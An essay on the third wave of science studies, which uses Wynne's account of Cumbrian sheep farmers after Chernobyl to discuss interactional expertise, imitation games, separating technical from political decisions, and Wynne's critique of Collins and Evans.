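In May 1986, after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the air over upland Britain. The caesium fell heavily but unevenly on the Lake District in Cumbria, where hill farmers live by selling lambs and have to sell them in late summer and autumn, before the valley grass runs out. Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), reconstructed what followed, drawing on long interviews with the farmers.

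Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the fallout as negligible. Then, on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. It said the ban would last about three weeks, which the farmers could manage because few hill lambs would be ready for sale before late August. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely. More than 4,000 British farms were under restriction at the time. In Cumbria, officials reduced the number from about 500 to 150 within three months, but those 150 were still under restriction when Wynne published his article.

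The farmers could not feed all their animals through the autumn, so the government let them sell contaminated lambs that were marked and could not be slaughtered until their radioactivity had fallen. The price of marked lambs collapsed. Lowland farmers bought many of them, waited for the caesium to leave the animals' bodies, and resold them at a large profit. Government scientists expected contamination to drop soon, so they advised the hill farmers not to sell yet. Farmers who followed this advice paid for extra feed and then lost their compensation because they had not sold within the required period.

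The scientists had relied on a model drawn from the wrong soil, alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up. They therefore expected the lambs to absorb caesium once, from grass contaminated by the rain, and then to recover. But the soil of the fells, the local hills, is acid peat, in which caesium remains mobile. Grass roots took it up again, and the sheep went on eating it. Researchers had studied peat before, but only for physical processes such as erosion. The mistake became apparent only after two more years of high readings.

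The farmers knew other things the scientists needed to know. In one experiment the scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of fellside and fenced sheep in to see whether it reduced their contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming open land and would lose condition inside fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given. Farmers also knew that they could not graze whole flocks on the cleaner valley grass, that gathering sheep from the open fells for testing was hard, and that conditions differed between farms in a single valley, though the official figures averaged them together.

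The farmers could have saved the bentonite experiment, but nothing in Wynne's account suggests that they knew how caesium behaves in peat. Correcting the prediction took people who could study soil chemistry, though the farmers could have told the scientists that the fells were unlike the places the scientists were used to.

The farmers also had their own reasons to distrust official reassurance. The Sellafield nuclear complex, formerly called Windscale, stands close to the farms. A reactor fire there in 1957 had spread radioactive material over much the same area, and farmers had to pour away milk for weeks. The authorities kept much about the fire secret, and its fuller history emerged only after 1987. The plant's operators had also given an official inquiry into childhood leukaemia misleading figures on earlier discharges. Collins and Evans counted the farmers' wariness of Sellafield as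 a local form of discrimination, which someone without this history would not have had.

Collins and Evans read Wynne's study as an encounter between two groups of specialists, one of which had no formal credentials, whereas many readers took it as proof that the public possesses scientific expertise. The farmers had contributory expertise in keeping sheep on hill pasture, and in some respects they knew more than the scientists from the agriculture ministry. To separate this knowledge from the farmers' stake in the outcome, Collins and Evans imagined that London financiers had bought the farms just before the Chernobyl explosion and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have acquired an owner's rights without acquiring the farmers' understanding of the sheep.

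This is a good description of the bentonite experiment, where the farmers' skill was directly relevant to a technical question. Wynne drew a different lesson, about how the farmers saw themselves and their relations with official institutions. Collins and colleagues later complained that he reported no interviews with the ministry's scientists, so readers hear only one side. Wynne mentioned that some scientists stayed on the farms for several days at a time, but described only what the farmers learned from this. Collins and colleagues wrote to him about the omission in August 2023 and had received no reply when they published. This omission weakens any conclusion about why the scientists ignored the farmers, but it does not affect the dates of the ban or the chemistry of the soil.

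### Who should learn whose language

Collins and Evans proposed that when two groups need to combine their knowledge, only one needs interactional expertise in the other's field, and that group must take responsibility for combining what both know. In Cumbria, the scientists should have learned enough about sheep to use the farmers' advice, which would not have required them to become farmers or the farmers to study radioactivity.

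The group in charge may take only what suits it, so Collins and Evans added that the other group should have a representative who knows enough of both fields to make sure they are combined with integrity. For the farmers, this could have been a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself. Collins and Evans also thought that anyone who translates between two fields needs interactional expertise in both, along with something like the skill of a teacher, journalist or novelist. They wanted such people to translate rather than campaign, but noted that the suitable organisations tended to be campaigning ones, and admitted that their suggestion was somewhat naive.

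The sociologist Steven Epstein documented how AIDS activists in San Francisco challenged the design of clinical trials for new treatments. They objected to double-blind tests, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug. At first, medical researchers did not think the activists had anything to contribute. The activists learned the language of the science, allied themselves with researchers who had similar doubts, and proposed workable alternatives. Scientists who had opposed them later congratulated them on their understanding. Researchers changed how they designed and ran trials, and some activists took on official roles in medical research.

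Epstein attributed the activists' success mostly to political pressure. Collins and colleagues accepted that pressure may have made scientists pay attention, but doubted that the activists would have succeeded without mastering the science. Both explanations are plausible, and the Cumbrian case partly supports Epstein's. Collins and Evans said the farmers had little influence because they lacked interactional expertise in science. But the farmers' warning about fences was in plain English, and scientists could understand that sheep lose condition in a pen without any shared knowledge of radiochemistry. The farmers may have failed because the ministry had no need to listen to them.

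Learning the science also has drawbacks. Collins and Evans acknowledged the objection that scientists admitted the activists only after the activists had come to resemble them in manner and perhaps in opinion. They also noted that it was unclear how well the activists represented the whole gay community, let alone everyone with AIDS. Few people have time for such an education, and Collins and colleagues concluded that outsiders without scientific training can rarely follow the activists' example.

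### The imitation game

Scientists can learn from farmers by talking to them only if talk can convey an understanding of practical work. Many philosophers have doubted that it can. In a long argument about artificial intelligence, Hubert Dreyfus maintained that computers could not be intelligent without bodies like ours. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins took Lenat's side on this point. He argued that a community could not develop a language for a practice without practising it, but that an individual could learn the language from practitioners.

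Collins and Evans turned this into the strong interactional hypothesis. They proposed that a person who has learned only the language of a field can, in principle, do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Such a person could talk about cycling as well as a cyclist can without being able to ride a bicycle. They admitted that Sacks's account was not reliable evidence, because he had written it for another purpose, and that the hypothesis might be wrong.

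Collins, Evans and colleagues tested the interactional expertise hypothesis with the imitation game, which Physics World's *spot the physicist* compared to a Turing test. An expert questions a practitioner and someone pretending to be one, and judges try to tell from the answers which is which. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reported the first games they had designed for this purpose, with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. In 2007 they turned to people who had been blind from a very early age. They expected the hypothesis to fail there and were surprised when it did not.

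Collins also played the game himself, after about a decade among gravitational-wave physicists. One physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist each answered them. Nine more physicists from the field then read the pairs of answers, knowing that Collins had written one of each pair. Seven could not tell which answers were his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

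The organisers had banned mathematical questions, asked nothing about the players' lives, and edited the answers to remove stylistic clues. These rules make sense in a test of whether someone can discuss a field's substance. But they also exclude the calculations physicists use to check their judgements, so Collins's success does not show that he could have settled a dispute that depended on such calculations.

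In 2015 Collins tried again with eight new questions and more players. Three gravitational-wave physicists also answered them, along with three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. When four other gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers, the three gravitational-wave physicists who had played averaged 27 and Collins scored 25. The astronomers and astrophysicists averaged 19, and the social scientists 17. These low scores show that the questions were hard enough to expose people outside the specialism, including capable physicists in the same department.

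Two other social scientists, with no special knowledge of the subject, marked the same answers and gave every group between 17 and 20. Collins concluded that all experts look alike to the public, which makes people easy to fool. Two markers are too few to establish that, but two physicists, one from optics and one from particle physics, also had trouble. On average, they rated Collins no higher than the astronomers or the social scientists.

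The second game also showed how quickly interactional expertise fades. One question was why engineers might put a detector underground. Collins thought the physicists had all got it wrong, because he remembered the main reason as escaping the effect of moving air on the mirrors. But over the previous ten years, researchers had found that effect to be small and had come to worry more about tiny ripples in the ground. By then he was attending only about one meeting a year. He could repair such gaps with a short conversation, but he found it much harder to keep up with whom to believe. The emails he saved from the first two days after a possible detection in September 2015 came from 45 people, and he roughly knew only 20 of them.

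Collins and Evans ask people who claim interactional expertise to consider honestly which questions they would fail in an imitation game, and whether those failures matter for what they want to say. They do not require people to pass the game before making the claim, and few could spend a decade preparing for it.

### Virtual diversity

In 2024 Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo applied these ideas to the argument that science would produce better knowledge if scientists came from a wider range of backgrounds. They supported a more diverse profession as a matter of justice, but thought it would improve the science only sometimes, because specialist groups are so small. Even if sheep farmers' children in Britain were as likely as anyone else's to become scientists, the few people studying caesium on the fells would be very unlikely to include one.

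The main exception is experience that a large part of the population shares. Early studies of primates, mostly by men, focused on aggression and species in which males dominate. As women entered the field, they studied other species and paid more attention to females, and researchers found a much wider range of social arrangements. Recruiting more women could have this effect because half the population could bring the missing perspective. Recruiting more widely would be far less likely to bring in someone who knew about hill sheep or a rare disease.

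Collins and colleagues therefore proposed virtual diversity, in which scientists acquire interactional expertise in outsiders' knowledge and bring it into the science on their behalf. They wanted this to become a norm of science, pursued as carefully as accurate measurement. In Siribinha, a fishing village in north-eastern Brazil, researchers spent long periods with the fishers and compared local knowledge with scientific classifications. They learned from the fishers when the fish spawned, and found that the official closed season was at the wrong time of year there. Changing it improved the fishers' lives and the conservation of the fish.

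The method demands a lot of both groups. The outsiders need a rich language for describing what they do and must be willing to let scientists into their lives. The scientists need the time and money to stay. Collins and colleagues warned that researchers might have a few superficial conversations and then claim to speak for a community, or take what was useful to them and leave. Scientists would also decide which outsiders know something valuable, a decision the ministry's scientists in Cumbria got wrong. A norm would oblige scientists to look for people like the farmers, but they could still decide that those people had nothing to teach them.

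*Social Studies of Science* published four critical comments in 2025. In *Can democracy save children's lives?*, Laurent objected to the "dualist" separation of knowledge questions from political ones, and argued that the proposal would need radical reworking to account for legitimacy. Collins and colleagues replied that science and politics can be hard to separate and still be distinct, like the oil and water in an emulsion. This is a fair defence of the distinction, but it does not explain why people who distrust scientists should accept an arrangement that puts scientists in charge.

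By their account, Banu Subramaniam argued that science's association with colonial oppression would keep the public alienated. They answered that scientists do science by trying to set aside emotional and historical commitments. This may be good advice for someone weighing evidence, but it does not answer Subramaniam, because virtual diversity depends on people who are willing to talk. A community with bitter memories of scientists may refuse to talk to them or say very little.

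Charles Thorpe raised a similar problem about Cumbria, where the farmers had long mistrusted the authorities and felt alienated from them. Collins and colleagues conceded that they had written clumsily about how much each side needed to learn. They said the scientists and the farmers almost certainly needed very different amounts of interactional expertise to understand each other. They also regretted that scientific authorities had been overbearing in the past, and thought that serious engagement with local groups would help but not solve the whole problem.

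Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor at the University of Michigan, argued that virtual diversity would erase the emotion, urgency and complex understanding that affected communities bring to a problem. Her example was the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, which began in 2014. Marc Edwards of Virginia Tech, a specialist on lead in water, concluded that the city's new supply from the Flint River had leached lead from the pipes. His intervention led the city to return to its former supply. She considered Edwards exactly the kind of translator that Collins and colleagues had in mind, but thought his focus on lead kept him from appreciating other dangers, such as Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch from bacteria in water.

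Collins and colleagues answered that someone who practised virtual diversity better would have dealt with all the residents' complaints. They saw Flint as a partial success, since Edwards had solved one part of the problem and shown how someone might solve the rest. Their answer makes the proposal hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on too little virtual diversity. Parthasarathy's conclusion also goes further than one case can support. Narrow specialism may not be the whole explanation, since the Virginia Tech team began by testing for a wide range of chemical and microbial contaminants and found only lead above federal standards.

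Flint is an awkward example for both sides because the residents did more than give a scientist information. They coordinated the sampling of 269 homes across the city, and Virginia Tech provided the technical plan, the analysis and the money. Parthasarathy has since made a broader case for this kind of involvement. According to the Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy on how to repair trust in science* (2026), she argued that distrust is a problem of innovation and expertise rather than communication, and pointed to India, which officially values useful inventions by people without credentials or money.

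Scientists who have worked closely with a community may also contradict what many people believe about it. Heterodox Academy's *The Well-Intended Perversion of Science Following the Flint Water Crisis* (2025) describes a conference session at which Edwards and two other researchers disputed the widespread belief that lead had permanently disabled a large group of Flint's children. They had found that the average blood lead level of Flint's children never exceeded the average for children in the rest of Michigan. An average can hide children with much higher exposure, so residents could reasonably ask about those children. Under virtual diversity, scientists would have to understand that question well enough to investigate it, but they would still decide what the answer was.

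## Separating technical questions from political ones

Specialists can find out why hill lambs stay radioactive, but a government must still decide whether to ban the meat and how much to pay the farmers. Collins and Evans therefore divided public decisions into two phases. In the technical phase, people establish what is the case, and only those with relevant expertise judge the answers. In the political phase, people decide what to do, and everyone affected has a say. Scientists can take part in both, since they are also citizens. The third wave limits participation only in the technical phase, so it is much less restrictive than it may sound, provided that people can tell the two phases apart.

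### Two ways of having a say

Collins and Evans distinguished the phases by four contrasts. The most basic is the source of people's right to speak, which is their stake in the outcome in the political phase and their relevant knowledge in the technical phase. Representation also differs. A survey or a vote can represent people's preferences, but specialists can contribute their knowledge only by taking part, because they have to respond to unexpected developments as the work goes on. In Cumbria, a questionnaire written before the bentonite experiment would probably not have asked about fences. For the same reason, delegation is possible only in the political phase, where someone with a stake in a decision can send a solicitor, because nobody can exercise a skill on another person's behalf.

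This last point fits awkwardly with their suggestion that a Greenpeace scientist might have represented the farmers. Such a scientist could have passed on what the farmers had already said, but would have had to consult them again whenever the ministry's scientists tried something new.

The last difference between the phases is how politics enters them. In the political phase it is extrinsic, meaning that people openly give their interests and values as reasons. In the technical phase it is intrinsic, meaning that it is mixed into the science and usually stays hidden until a historian or sociologist uncovers it.

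Collins and Evans show that the two kinds of right are separate by imagining that London financiers buy the Cumbrian farms as a weekend resort. The new owners could immediately vote on an offer of compensation or instruct a lawyer to reject it, but they would have no place in the core-set. The farmers should still be in it, even though they would no longer own the sheep.

The thought experiment shows that having a stake is different from having knowledge, even though the real farmers had both. But the new owners would also want something different from the land. A farmer who has to sell lambs before the grass runs out needs to know when the meat will be fit to eat, while the owner of a weekend resort may care more about whether guests can safely walk on the fells. The sale doesn't change what anyone knows, but it may change which technical questions are worth asking, and so which experts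 are relevant.

Planning disputes are a more realistic example. Collins and Evans observed that people who live near a proposed quarry know very well how it would damage their surroundings, but may know nothing of its benefits to the wider region. A quarry tends to lower house prices and to bring jobs, wages and customers for small shops. Better-off residents' interests therefore match their knowledge of the damage, while people who work for a weekly wage may understand the damage equally well and still want the quarry. Collins and Evans admitted that technical and political questions are much harder to separate for products such as cars, because drivers' experience helps to shape the design and drivers are also citizens with views on fuel and pollution.

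### Why political influence on science does not justify itself

Sociologists had spent thirty years showing that politics is always present in science, and some readers concluded that no technical phase could be free of it. Collins and Evans answered with the Edinburgh phrenology dispute, in which Shapin had found that local politics influenced what scientists saw in the brain. They accepted his finding and asked whether the scientists should therefore have consulted Edinburgh's politicians about the brain's structure. They expected nearly everyone to say no and to regard such consultation as bias.

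They argue that showing an influence exists does not justify it. If researchers found that outside pressures affected court verdicts, few people would propose giving those pressures a larger part in trials. Most would try to reduce them, even if they never expected to remove them completely. Scientists can likewise try to keep politics out of their judgements, knowing they will partly fail.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks science might as well be openly political because it is already political in secret. It is less reassuring to people who distrust the specialists. Scientists cannot easily reduce an influence they do not notice, and Shapin described the one in Edinburgh more than a century after the fact. If all the specialists have similar backgrounds and employers, excluding outsiders from the technical phase may protect the specialists' shared bias.

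### Four types of science

The technical phase can settle more in some sciences than in others, so Collins and Evans classified sciences by how soon specialists are likely to agree. In normal science there are no major disputes, and specialists can act as consultants, although lawyers can challenge even a routine procedure in court.

Golem science is science that could become normal science but on which the core-set has not yet agreed. Collins and Evans's examples in 2002 were whether certain GM potatoes affected the stomach linings of rats, and how strong the causal link was between BSE and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. They saw no reason for anyone outside specialist laboratories and medical schools to influence the answers. But they did not want to let certified specialists alone decide what to do in the meantime, because the specialists did not yet have the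 answers and might have been working on questions that didn't match the public's concerns. They therefore argued that the public should have more influence than in normal science, and gradually less as the specialists approach agreement, which may take decades.

Historical sciences study unique events that nobody can repeat in a laboratory, such as the long-term weather or the effects of GM crops on whole ecosystems. Collins and Evans expected no agreement on such questions in the foreseeable future, because the systems are too complicated to model accurately and may be chaotic. The institutions that bring experts and the public together would have to be more permanent than those for Golem science.

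In reflexive historical science, the outcome also depends on what people decide to do. Global warming is the main example, since future temperatures depend partly on political and ethical debates that have not yet taken place. Experts on politics, policy and society therefore belong in the technical phase alongside the natural scientists. The resulting policies regulate how people live, so they can succeed only if much of the public also takes part.

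The classification works better for single questions than for whole subjects. Collins and Evans called global warming a historical question on which nobody should expect agreement soon, but within a few years scientists had reached a robust consensus that people were changing the climate. How warm the world will be in a hundred years still depends on how much fuel people burn. A government that treated the whole subject as permanently uncertain would have given public opinion too much weight on whether people were changing the climate. It would have paid too little attention to politics on the question of future warming if it had treated the whole subject as settled.

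### The climate test

Demeritt (2006), in *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, tested the scheme on the American dispute over global warming. It worked well on the Oregon petition, whose signatories declared there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic heating. Opponents of emission cuts emphasised that more than 17,000 people had signed, including several Nobel prizewinners. The organiser, Frederick Seitz, was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, but he was a solid-state physicist, and most of the other signatories had no special knowledge of the climate either. Under the scheme, they have the same right as anyone else to campaign against emission cuts, but their signatures do not count as evidence about the atmosphere.

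The dispute over the "hockey stick" was more difficult. The climate scientist Michael Mann and colleagues published this graph in the late 1990s. It showed average temperatures in the northern hemisphere over the past thousand years, with a sharp rise at the end. They had reconstructed most of it from tree rings, ice cores, corals and sediments, which involved many judgements that critics could contest. In 2005 Stephen McIntyre, a former mining engineer, and Ross McKitrick, an economist, argued that Mann's statistical techniques tended to produce hockey sticks even from random data. On the third wave's own principles, their occupations were no reason to ignore them, because people can learn statistics without studying the climate. In June 2006 an expert committee of the National Academy of Sciences largely vindicated the reconstruction. The case suggests that the technical phase has to include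 some outsiders before anyone knows whether they are right.

Demeritt found two problems with the scheme. One, which Wynne, Jasanoff and Rip had also raised, was that deciding what to ask is a political act. Climate scientists commonly treated warming as a global problem and counted a tonne of greenhouse gas the same wherever it came from. Many developing countries complained that this ignored the difference between "luxury" emissions from fossil fuels in rich countries and "survival" emissions from farming in poor ones. A physicist has good reason to add the two together, because the source of a gas does not change its effect on the climate, but governments that do the same in a treaty are making a choice about fairness.

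Demeritt thought it a more serious problem that politicians kept asking scientists to settle what was really a political argument. The United States set up a climate research programme in 1990 and spent more than $16 billion on it in ten years, then a further $8 billion under George W. Bush, without coming much closer to agreement on policy. It spent only a tiny fraction of such sums on renewable energy, and even less on preparing for a warmer climate. Demeritt argued that when supporters present a policy as required by the science, people who dislike it for other reasons can only attack the science. In 2005 Lord May, the former chief scientific adviser, urged the leaders of the G8 countries to agree on a "scientifically-determined target" for greenhouse gases. Britain's environment minister, Margaret Beckett, asked whether science could determine how much climate change was too much.

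This explains rather well how an argument about energy became one about tree rings, but it is less convincing as evidence that separating facts from politics causes deadlock. Fossil fuel companies were helping to pay for the campaign against the science, and other governments ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, based on the same research. May's proposal also broke the third wave's rule, since he asked scientists to choose how much risk the world should accept. Still, the episode shows that a formal boundary between facts and politics will not stop politicians from passing difficult choices to scientists, or stop opponents from attacking the scientists who are given those choices.

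### Rejecting advice openly

The 2002 article did not explain what politicians should do with the answers from the technical phase. In Cardiff University's online summary of their 2010 paper, Collins, Weinel and Evans admitted that the article had a "political vacuum" at its heart. They recommended asking and answering as many technical questions as was reasonable, and making the answers as public as possible before anyone made the decision, which would always be political.

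Martin Weinel, whose doctorate Collins and Evans supervised, turned this into a more exact rule, which he called the minimal default position in *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2010). When experts agree on a technical answer with enough certainty, the government may still choose any policy, but it may not justify the policy by misrepresenting what the experts think. For example, if experts agree that a pesticide is safe, ministers may ban it because they want the whole country to farm organically, but not on the grounds that experts consider it dangerous or are unsure about it.

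Weinel had developed the rule to address the South African government's refusal, between 1998 and 2000, to provide the antiretroviral drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV. Under the rule, Mbeki and his ministers could not justify the refusal by claiming a scientific controversy that did not exist, but they could have refused because they did not want to depend on foreign drug companies, and the public could have argued about that reason.

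The rule governs only what politicians say, so it would not by itself have protected any children from infection. A government that openly gave a terrible reason would have complied with it. The rule's practical value depends on whether voters, courts or the press penalize a government for giving a terrible reason, which is more likely in some countries than in others.

The rule also needs a way of deciding when experts agree with enough certainty. Weinel left this to the political phase, where people would choose a scale of certainty and a cut-off point before the experts reported. If the experts thought GM food safe but fell below the cut-off, the government could not defend its policy by calling the food safe or defend a ban by calling it unsafe. He also suggested that a committee could be made to reach a single position by majority vote, with the chair deciding a tie. This would give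 ministers an answer, but a tie shows that the experts disagree, and calling the result a consensus would itself misreport what they think. In a footnote he allowed that experts who are too uncertain to agree could present their different positions, which is a better solution.

Collins and Evans later wrote that advisers should not exaggerate their certainty to influence a decision, and that politicians should not demand firm conclusions where none are possible (quoted in Caudill 2020, *Expertise in Political Contexts*). Caudill, a professor of law, also describes an apparent breach by politicians. In September 2016 a storm in South Australia blew down transmission towers and caused a blackout. Conservative politicians blamed the state's reliance on wind power, although officials had told them that wind power was not the problem. They were free to oppose wind farms for other reasons, such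 as cost, but not to invent a technical finding against them.

### The Owls

If politicians may not misreport how strongly experts agree, someone independent has to report it. *Why Democracies Need Science* (Collins and Evans, 2017) proposed a new institution for this, called the Owls. Its members would be mostly sociologists of science, with a few scientists who understood how science works as a social activity. They would advise governments on how strongly the relevant experts agreed and whether an apparent controversy was genuine, and leave policy decisions to politicians.

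Sociologists would do this job because scientists believe in and fiercely champion their own work, which makes them poor judges of how widely others accept it. Caudill quotes the book's claim that the strength of a consensus is a fact about a group of people rather than about nature, and that there are now "grades of consensus" where an earlier generation saw only truth.

Weinel has proposed four tests that could help identify counterfeit scientific controversies. According to Caudill, a controversy is counterfeit if the challengers' claims are not scientific, if the challengers lack relevant expertise, if the dispute continues only outside the expert community, or if the challengers have done no scientific work to support their claims. The Oregon petition would probably fail the expertise test. McIntyre and McKitrick would be harder to dismiss because they had published a statistical argument.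 Anyone applying the tests to them would have to decide whether skill in statistics was relevant enough, which would require understanding the temperature reconstruction they disputed.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a similar point about the whole proposal in *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*. He thought the Owls might be very valuable if they published a report alongside each National Academy report, but doubted that they could judge the state of a controversy without also judging the science. His doubt seems justified for new disputes. By 1996, Owls could easily have seen that physicists no longer took Joseph Weber's claims about gravitational waves seriously, but twenty-five years earlier they would have had to decide whose objections to him deserved attention.

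Shields (2020), in *Do Democracies Need KnOWLedge?*, also objected that consensus does not guarantee truth, that the Owls might not be neutral, and that an institution open to only two occupations looks elitist. The first objection is correct but does not count heavily against the proposal, because the Owls would report agreement, not certify that the experts were right. In the late 1980s, Owls might have accurately described a common expectation that BSE would behave like scrapie, but ministers would still have been misled unless the report also explained how little evidence supported that expectation. Choosing the Owls is a more serious problem. Collins and Evans had accused much of their own field of sympathising with the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine, so they would have to say which sociologists they trusted to grade a consensus on vaccines.

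### Elective modernism

These arrangements assume that governments should want to hear from scientists. Politicians need advice before anyone knows which experts are right, so the usual reason for listening to scientists, that science works, is not enough. Collins and Evans therefore defend science as a moral choice in their mature position, elective modernism.

In *Populism and science*, Collins and Evans started from the norms of science that Robert Merton had described. Merton had justified these norms on the grounds that they helped scientists produce useful knowledge. Collins and Evans kept the norms, dropped that justification and added other values, such as honesty and clarity. They held it to be self-evidently better to look for ways a claim could be wrong than not to look, to ignore the personal characteristics of whoever makes it, and to avoid self-interest and dishonesty. They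 thought a society that preferred the opposite would obviously be a dystopia. On their view, a community that tries to live up to these values deserves special attention when it gives advice.

As Caudill explains, elective modernism distinguishes the scientific values of the technical phase from the democratic values of the political phase. This distinction replaces the idea, which critics had long attacked, that experts supply pure facts and politicians add values. In the technical phase, an adviser may appeal to honesty or to the need for evidence, but may not reject a finding because its consequences would be unwelcome. Collins and Evans compared scientific experts to an independent judiciary and a free press, which make it harder for a government to do exactly as it wants. Experts would still only advise, because letting them decide would replace populism with technocracy, or rule by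 experts.

Shalizi objected that an appeal to what is self-evident could support almost anything. A believer in oracles could ask, just as indignantly, how anyone could prefer the opinions of people who had ignored the gods. He thought a simpler reason to prefer observation was that it is generally far more reliable. Collins and Evans had noted that observations are sometimes wrong, but a fallible method can still be much better than the alternatives.

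The book argues that governments should keep consulting economists about the future of the economy despite their poor record of predicting it. Shalizi replied that governments might do better to design policies that don't depend on forecasts. The moral argument gives a reason to listen to economists who work honestly, but a finance minister also has to know how far to rely on a particular forecast, and the forecasters' record is better evidence of that than their integrity. Elective modernism is more persuasive on conduct, because people who have no idea whether a new drug is safe can still object when a company hides the results of a trial.

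### Deciding what to ask

Someone has to choose a question before specialists can answer it, and the scheme's supporters agree that this choice is political. Weinel adopted a model that Evans and Alexandra Plows published in 2007, in which the political phase frames the issue, sets priorities and fixes the standards for judging the experts' work. Some choices make the technical phase unnecessary. If everyone in a country preferred small, local sources of energy for their own sake, nobody would need to establish whether nuclear power stations were safe.

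A question handed to experts can still contain a value judgement, especially if it includes the word "safe". Measuring the caesium in a lamb takes technical skill, but the measurement does not determine how much caesium people should accept in their meat. Weinel treated the safety of AZT as a technical matter, and the experts advised that its benefits in preventing infection outweighed its risks. That comparison includes a judgement about how bad a side effect is compared with a child's infection with HIV. The judgement caused no trouble because hardly anyone would have weighed the two differently enough to reverse the answer. But if a pesticide slightly raised the risk of a disease and greatly increased a harvest, people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether it was safe.

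One remedy is to ask narrower questions, such as how many infections a drug would prevent and how many patients it would harm. Specialists can answer these with less reliance on their own values, but the answers may be less useful to a minister who has to act. Pamuk, in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, described this as a double bind for scientific committees. To be useful, they have to help a government set and reach its goals, but that requires judgements about values and uncertain evidence, and making those judgements loses them some of the neutrality that gives them authority. Caudill noticed a related gap in the third wave's account. Scientists often disagree about how much evidence of a danger a government should need before it acts, and they cannot resolve that by observation and theory alone.

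The question may also need to change as the work goes on. Weinel recognised that experts have to help frame questions because they know better which ones can be answered, and Evans and Plows wanted influence to flow in both directions. The two phases therefore cannot be two consecutive meetings. In Cumbria, the ministry first asked how long caesium would take to leave a lamb's body, and only later learned to ask whether the grass on the fells would keep taking up caesium.

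The distinction still helps check the reasons people give. A minister should have a measurement to support the claim that "the lambs are contaminated", and should expect the farmers to respond to the claim that "the farmers can bear the cost". But Weinel wrote that the third wave preferred broad and informed debate in the political phase and was not otherwise concerned with exactly how people should organise it. The farmers were entitled to tell the ministry that it was asking the wrong question, but the scheme included no procedure for making the ministry ask a different one.

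## Wynne's objection that public disputes are about more than facts

After Chernobyl, the agriculture ministry wanted to know how long caesium would stay in a lamb. The Cumbrian farmers also wanted to know whether the caesium had really come from Chernobyl, and why they should believe the people who told them so. Framing means choosing what a public issue is about, and so which questions, facts and people count as relevant. Collins and Evans left framing to the political phase and concentrated on who should judge the answers. Wynne thinks that much of the conflict is about framing, and that institutions usually impose one frame without admitting they chose it.

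Wynne (2003) answered Collins and Evans in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, a year after their article appeared. He objected to what his subtitle calls "the hegemony of propositionalism", the habit of treating a public issue as a set of factual claims that someone has to judge. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, restated the argument and complained that critics had narrowed his questions to fit their own premises. They were asking how much expertise the public has, while he wanted to know what people are objecting to when they reject expert advice, which he thought was seldom just a factual claim.

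### Trust and dependence

Wynne argues that most people encounter science as advice from an institution with power over them. He distinguishes science as research from science as public authority. A paper on soil chemistry is research, but when a ministry official uses it to tell a farmer not to sell lambs yet, the farmer also has to consider who is giving the advice, how they have behaved before and who will bear the consequences if the advice is wrong. Wynne concludes that public concerns about risk are always partly concerns about depending on other people, and that it is rational to have them.

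Wynne had made a similar argument about apprentices in the radioactive materials industry, who saw no need to learn the science of radioactivity for their own safety. In his view they relied on their understanding of their employer and workplace, so their technical ignorance was "a function of social intelligence". Collins and Evans asked whether he would say the same about apprentices who paid cheques into a bank without understanding economics. Anyone who lives in a smoothly running society trusts strangers this way. The apprentices had special knowledge only if experience had taught them something about their employer that other people did not know.

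The bank comparison is a good reply to anyone who calls the apprentices experts. It does not refute Wynne's premise, because bank customers also respond to how a bank behaves, and may take their money out if it misleads them. But trust can be reasonable without making anyone safer. An apprentice may be right that his employer is honest, and the employer may still be mistaken about a dose of radiation.

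### What the word "risk" assumes

Governments commonly describe nuclear power and GM crops as "risk issues". According to Wynne, this label assumes that the public cares only about risk. On that assumption, anyone who still objects after hearing the experts' assessment must have rejected or misunderstood the science. He argues that institutions reinvented the deficit model each time they abandoned it because officials still thought the issue was risk, and so could explain dissent only as ignorance.

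Wynne also thinks that "risk" describes only some of what experts do not know. As Collins and Evans summarise his scheme, people face risk when they know the odds, uncertainty when they know what might matter but not the odds, and ignorance when they do not know what might matter. They face indeterminacy when the result depends on how other people will use a technology, which nobody can guarantee. Regulators typically treat all four as risk.

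The dispute over 2,4,5-T shows why indeterminacy matters. A British scientific committee concluded that the weedkiller was safe if people took appropriate precautions. Farm workers replied that they could not take those precautions in the conditions where they sprayed. Both statements could be true, and the committee's conclusion could still be of little use to the workers.

Wynne argues more generally that people may call knowledge invalid either because the evidence does not support it or because it does not bear on what matters to them. He accuses Collins and Evans of reducing relevance to validity, so that someone who objects that a claim is beside the point appears to be calling it false. In his example, a society that gave priority to environmental sustainability might want knowledge of how a whole system behaves, and accept less precision than a laboratory can achieve by excluding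 most of that system.

The accusation is only partly fair. Collins and Evans had allowed that specialists might be working on the wrong questions, and they presented the weedkiller case as an argument for wider participation. But they were interested in the farm workers mainly as a source of extra knowledge. The workers did know more than the committee about spraying, but the two sides also disagreed about whether "safe" should mean safe when people follow the instructions or safe in ordinary use. Knowledge of spraying could not settle that disagreement.

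Wynne also attributes to Collins and Evans the view that nuclear power is "only" a question of safety because parliament has already decided everything else democratically. He calls this view absurd. The third wave does not depend on that view, since Weinel's version of the third wave lets people reject nuclear power for reasons unrelated to safety.

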